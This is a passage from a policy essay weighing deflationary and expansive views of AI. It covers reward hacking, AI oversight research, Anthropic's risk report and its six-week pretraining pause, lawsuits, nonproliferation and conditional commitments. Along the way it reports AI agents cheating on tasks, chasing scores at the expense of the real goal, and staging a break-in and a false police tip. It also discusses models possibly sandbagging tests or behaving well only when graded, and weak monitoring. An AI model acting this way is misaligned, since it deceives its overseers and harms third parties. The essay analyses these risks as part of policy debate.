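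Both readings also call for research on *generalisation*, which is how behaviour learned in one setting carries over to others. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) takes its title from a claim that small cheats are a sign of worse behaviour when the stakes are higher. The evidence is mixed. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August that models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. Che and Wu (2026) found in *Greed Is Learned* that reinforcement learning could lead a model to chase any score it was shown, even in new kinds of task and at the expense of the real goal.

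Vaid's results are less clear. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. A habit that disappears with the conversation is much less dangerous than one that training has built into the model, so it matters which kind a developer is dealing with.

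Research on overseeing systems more capable than their overseers relies more on the expansive view. In a proposal called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Debate is meant to help the person recognise flaws they couldn't find alone, when the rival system points them out. Researchers also study whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are.

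The case for this research depends on a forecast about AI capability. Nobody can read the whole of the Riemann proof, so people already rely on systems whose work they can't follow, but in mathematics Lean can check that work. A deflationist who thinks LLMs excel only where a machine can check the answer will expect no superhuman work elsewhere, and so nothing to evaluate through debate. A deflationist who expects a mindless predictor to produce superhuman business plans or medical advice has as much reason as anyone to fund the research.

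### How much of this is ordinary engineering

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed the mostly peer-reviewed literature on AI safety to see what researchers in the field do. They found much practical work on current systems, such as making models robust against misleading inputs and working out how they reach their answers. They see this work as a natural extension of how engineers have long made other technologies safe. They think presenting AI safety as a field about human extinction puts off people who would otherwise do this work or support it.

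Their review supports funding safety research on the deflationary view, because most of that research doesn't depend on claims about machine minds. But it covers peer-reviewed papers, so it is likely to understate how much work there is on deception, much of which AI companies and small research groups publish themselves. It also shows what researchers study, which may differ from what most needs studying.

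Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?*, propose that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They object to reserving the term for future catastrophes and to treating the field as a branch of safety engineering. Under their definition, work on bias and privacy counts as AI safety alongside work on scheming machines, and funders should judge each project on its merits. In principle, this would answer AlgorithmWatch's complaint that present harms get pushed aside, but a broad definition doesn't determine how funding is divided.

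The definition is less helpful when a project has two aims. A company may stop its agent from deleting other teams' files to prevent harm, to sell more subscriptions, or both. The files are equally safe in each case, so a funder should care more about what the work achieves than about why someone does it.

### Does alignment research speed up AI?

Some critics think the commercial benefit of alignment research is a reason not to fund it at all. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of its runs is much easier to sell than one that cheats in half of them. InternetUA reports that Gray Swan's tracker is meant to help businesses judge the risks of using particular models, so a good score also helps sell the model. More sales pay for more computing power, which may bring dangerous capabilities sooner.

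Alignment research could do more harm than good if it speeds up AI development, because that leaves less time for other precautions. Nobody has measured either effect, but if the research cut the chance of a catastrophe by 10% and the lost time raised it by more than about 11%, the overall risk would increase.

Unusually, this objection is strongest for people with the expansive view. Someone who thinks AI will never be very dangerous has little reason to worry about it arriving sooner, and will see a more useful product as a benefit.

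The objection is also a weaker argument against public funding than it seems. If fixing a fault is profitable, companies will mostly pay for it themselves, so a government grant would add little speed or safety. The small gain in safety is the better reason to spend public money elsewhere. Companies have much less reason to pay for published comparisons that may embarrass them, or for studies of whether their models behave well only when a grader is present, because this work doesn't make a product easier to sell in the short run. Public money is likely to make the most difference there.

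It is also a reply to deflationists who would leave alignment to the manufacturer. People expect manufacturers to make their tools work, but they don't usually let manufacturers be the only ones to test safety features such as brakes.

### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the risk that misalignment in its models would lead to a catastrophe. The company rated this risk low, up from very low in February. One of its main claims was that the models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.

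In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

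The review was fairly light. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, although it removed nothing. The reviewers had little reason to be harsh under those terms, which makes their criticism more credible.

A deflationist can readily agree that the models were too limited to cause a catastrophe, so for now the two views arrive at the same estimate. But the estimate combines two quite different things:

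risk = chance that a model is dangerously misaligned × chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it were

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of trying to cause harm and a 1% chance of succeeding if it tries. The risk of harm is then 0.1%. If new abilities raise the chance of success to 30%, the risk rises to 3%, even though the model is no worse aligned than before. Alignment research lowers the chance that a model tries to cause harm, but this may take years. A low risk today is therefore a poor reason to delay the research, unless one is confident that capabilities will stay limited.

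There are signs that AI capabilities won't stay limited. In 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* already relied partly on limited capabilities. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. AISI's Zero Energy results followed a month later. They covered only OpenAI's models and one kind of skill, but they show how quickly a judgment that models are too limited can become outdated.

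The argument could fail even before a model becomes dangerous, because a company can't rely on its models' limits if it no longer knows what they are. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The people who now agree could decide in advance which test results would mean they can no longer rely on a model's limited capability as evidence that it is safe. A deflationist who expects progress to level off gives up little by accepting such a threshold, because they don't expect any model to reach it. If a model does reach it, the company would have to show that alignment training and safeguards make the model safe. METR's reviewers did not think Anthropic had shown this.

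## A measure that depends on the answer: slowing development

A company that can't show that its models are safe can stop making them more capable until it does. This delays the benefits of better AI to gain time, and the time is valuable only if something dangerous is coming. Backups, incident reports and tests for cheating, by contrast, would be useful even if AI stopped improving tomorrow.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

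Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a small slowdown on November 30, 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security around the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, according to the reasons quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

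He may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees are moving from capabilities work to safety. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Existing models stay on sale. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

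The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, has estimated how much time such measures buy. Its figures appear in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
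| Waiting 60–90 days, which Amodei proposes as a law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

The first figure is presumably so small because research continues during the delay, and Anthropic can use the results once pretraining begins. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimates also assume that AI will increasingly do the research that improves AI. Someone who thinks progress comes mainly from bigger training runs would expect Anthropic to lose most of the six weeks and its competitors to lose nothing.

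Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the AI Futures Project's estimate, since a delay can erase much of one company's lead and barely change when the technology arrives. Investors don't seem to have expected a large cost. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, eleven days after the company's stock market debut. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, although another reader thought that an employee would expose a fake pause.

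### A lawsuit to stop everyone

On November 12, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California court under the state's law against unfair business practices (Reuters, in Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They are asking for two orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would bar each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best system on the day of filing. The second would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

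Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with past incidents, such as the OpenAI agents' break-in and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. It then turns to the future. It describes today's systems as "the least capable they will ever be", but mostly it quotes the defendants. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

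The remedy is a poor match for the incidents. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip, was already on the market, and neither order would take it offline. The incidents show that companies lose track of what their agents do, which is a reason for monitoring and containment. To justify a freeze on better models, the plaintiffs need the forecasts, and an executive's guess of 25% has no firmer basis than anyone else's. The court would also have to decide whether a model that is better at programming but worse at reading charts counts as "more capable."

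### The premises on each side

The case for slowing down has six premises, of which only the first two are about AI as it is now:

1. AI systems already do harmful things that their developers didn't intend. *(Present)*
2. Developers can't yet reliably prevent this. *(Present)*
3. Capabilities will soon improve faster than methods for controlling them. *(Future)*
4. A more capable system's failure could do catastrophic or permanent harm. *(Future)*
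5. People would use the extra time to make AI much safer. *(Future)*
6. Enough developers would slow down to make a difference. *(Future)*

The case against it also mixes the two:

1. AI is already useful, so withholding new models has a cost. *(Present)*
2. Better AI would cure diseases and reduce poverty, so delay costs lives. *(Future)*
3. Chinese developers are less than a year behind. *(Present)*
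4. They would carry on, and authoritarian states might then lead. *(Future)*
5. Developers can keep the risks small by building carefully. *(Future)*

Transcripts and test results can settle much of the argument about the present, and a deflationist can readily accept the first two premises for slowing. Those premises support repairing today's systems, but the case for delay also needs the third and fourth. Amodei relied on the third in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. Someone who expects progress to level off will reject that premise, and will be below the break-even credence at which a halt becomes worthwhile.

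People who accept the danger still disagree about the fifth premise. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work will be enough for later ones. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. In July, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

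Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h but now thinks 85 is more accurate, and he wants the car to stop. If six more generations of Claude led to superintelligence, a 14-day wait after each would add only 84 days.

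The sixth premise matters most to a company deciding alone. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. A reader of StanislavKrym's post defended this with rough numbers. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads, but only 60% if someone else does. Stopping alone then looks like a mistake. But stopping might also persuade others to stop. If a joint slowdown had a 90% chance of going well and others followed with probability r, stopping would be better when

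0.9r + 0.6(1 − r) > 0.8

or when r is above two-thirds. The trouble with this reasoning is that every company can use it. Each may consider itself the careful one and keep going, though they can't all be right.

A joint commitment would avoid the problem, but it might break antitrust law. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a suit that accuses the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow down together. Another lawsuit accuses all four of going too fast. A law that set the pace would be a sounder basis for coordination than a private agreement.

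### Limits on who may have powerful models

A milder way to slow the spread of dangerous abilities is to restrict who may build or obtain powerful models, for example by requiring licences to build advanced models or banning the publication of their weights. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such policies in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay and call them *nonproliferation*, after the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

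Their objection is partly practical. Knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would need ever more surveillance. Even then, one leak of a model's weights can defeat the policy. The policy would also leave everyone dependent on a few companies' models, so a single flaw could affect thousands of products. They prefer resilience, which works no matter who has the model. They argue that drastic measures designed for a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

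They take this view because they believe risks come mainly from the use of AI, which they expect to spread slowly. They point out that hospitals and courts still mostly use decades-old statistical methods for important predictions. When the software company Epic sold hospitals a more complex tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the tool missed two-thirds of cases.

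AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. Its main concern is AI companies, which can use a new model for AI research immediately. It predicted that this would lead, within two to ten years, to a loop in which AI improves AI until the models can do things that sceptics had ruled out.

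The figure for doctors doesn't prove much, since asking a chatbot for a second opinion is very different from letting it treat patients. The point about AI companies is much stronger. An email filter or a new cipher protects its owner from outside attacks, but it doesn't help a laboratory control a system running on its own computers. This is also a problem for nonproliferation, because licences would leave the best models in the laboratories where the AI Futures Project expects the danger to begin. The project's argument better supports inspecting and slowing those laboratories than keeping models from everyone else.

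The AI Futures Project also rejects treating "speculative risk" as a separate, low-priority category and waiting to prepare until a risk is immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative in the sense that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, but a poorly understood risk can still be large. Waiting for better evidence is safe only if the evidence will arrive early enough to act on. If an international agreement takes five years to negotiate and clear signs of danger appear two years before the danger itself, a government that waits for those signs will be three years late.

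Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer, because they want governments to investigate such risks. So the two groups could fund the same research, but they disagree about expensive measures that have to start before the research is finished.

Their dispute about intelligence has little bearing on this. Narayanan and Kapoor say that intelligence has no single scale and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. The AI Futures Project replies that size has no single scale either, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. It isn't sure how much the point matters. Either group would be just as alarmed by an AI that took over its own development if they called its ability power instead of intelligence.

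### Who might want a halt

A deflationist can want to stop AI development without expecting superhuman AI. An employer can replace a translator with a system that understands nothing, as long as customers tolerate the results. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes, whether or not its computers are thinking. And a few companies can gain great power by selling a product that everyone depends on. Anthropic's stock market debut raised $81 billion, the largest such sum on record, as Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

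| | Reason to slow down | Reason to carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Deflationary view | AI costs jobs, uses energy and concentrates power, for the sake of an unreliable product | AI is a useful tool, and nothing about it justifies emergency measures |
| Expansive view | People don't yet know how to control a mind more capable than their own | Artificial minds could cure diseases, and careful developers should build them first |

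You can therefore tell little from someone's row about whether they want a halt. But the two groups who want one would design it differently. Someone worried about jobs wants to limit what companies sell, for example by banning commercial translation software, and would not object to an experimental model that never leaves the laboratory. Someone worried about loss of control may fear that model most, and the ban would do almost nothing about AI that improves itself. Anthropic's late start to pretraining does almost nothing for a translator.

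A freeze might make concentrated power worse. The order that the nonprofits want would hold each company at its own best system, so today's leaders would keep their positions until a court lifted the order. A deflationist whose main concern is monopoly would do better to ask for competition rules or public ownership.

### Where having a mind does matter

The welfare of AI systems is different, because what people owe an AI system depends on whether it has a mind. If a model can suffer, training it on distressing tasks, running a million copies or deleting it might wrong the model, even if no person is harmed. If it can't, none of this matters for the model's sake, and money spent on its comfort is wasted.

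Even here, the relevant question is closer to whether AI can feel than whether it is intelligent, since a mouse can suffer without being able to do algebra, and a system might do algebra without feeling anything. Watching a system's behaviour usually settles questions about accidents, but it wouldn't settle this one, because a model trained on human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any. Someone unsure could still support precautions that take little effort, such as storing retired models instead of deleting them. No measure that requires large sacrifices makes sense on both views, because almost all of the benefit depends on the system being able to feel.

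### Agreeing in advance when to stop

People who disagree about slowing down now may agree on what would make them slow down later. In a *conditional commitment*, a company or government says in advance what it will do if a specific finding appears. For example, a company might promise to stop training larger models if one of its models can do most of its research staff's work and outside reviewers haven't approved the safeguards.

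The invented payoffs for the government's four choices show why this is attractive. Suppose one official puts the probability of broadly capable AI at 0.1 and another puts it at 0.7. The plan with a trigger, described earlier, gains 1 unit if systems stay limited and 45 if they become broadly capable.

| Expected value | Official at 0.1 | Official at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rules only | 7.6 | 5.2 |
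| Halt now | −21 | 33 |
| Reporting, with a halt if triggered | 5.4 | 31.8 |

Each official would lose about 28 units if the other's preferred option were chosen. Under the conditional plan, the sceptic would lose only 2.2 units and the worried official 1.2.

The plan is worth less if the promised halt might not happen. With only an even chance that the halt happens on time, the plan's gain in the capable future might fall to about 32.5, halfway between 45 and the 20 units from reporting alone. The worried official would then be 10 units worse off than with an immediate halt. The sceptic would lose only about one more unit, so people who fear AI have much more reason than sceptics to insist on enforcement.

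Current commitments are weak in this respect. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he doesn't name any finding that would convince it. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI said in the autumn that it had paused training its most capable models until they had additional safeguards, but it didn't say in that statement which safeguards would be enough. In both cases, the company that profits from continuing decides whether it has met its own condition. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September, asks for outside safety checks but has no mandatory timetable or penalty, as EconoTimes notes.

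Ortutay reports that Amodei wants a law to go further and block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. That would take the decision away from the company. Lifland agrees that governments should have this power, but expects every use to be contested because the science of risk assessment is so poor. A model might deliberately underperform on the test, or cross the threshold between tests. A regulator facing an ambiguous result, a falling stock market and a Chinese rival would be under great pressure to delay by asking for another study.

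He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector can measure computing power without judging whether a model is dangerous, so a cap is harder to dispute. But a cap restricts research even when nothing is wrong, so the sceptic would have to accept its drawbacks from the first day. That removes the bargain that made the trigger acceptable to both officials.

A better trigger would leave less to judgment. It could rely on a test that an outside body runs on a fixed schedule, with training stopping automatically if the company missed the test or refused access. The commitment should also say what would end the pause, since a sceptic is unlikely to agree to a halt that could last forever. But a trigger helps only if a warning comes before the damage is done, and none of this would satisfy Häggström, who thinks AI development may already be on the verge of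 disaster.
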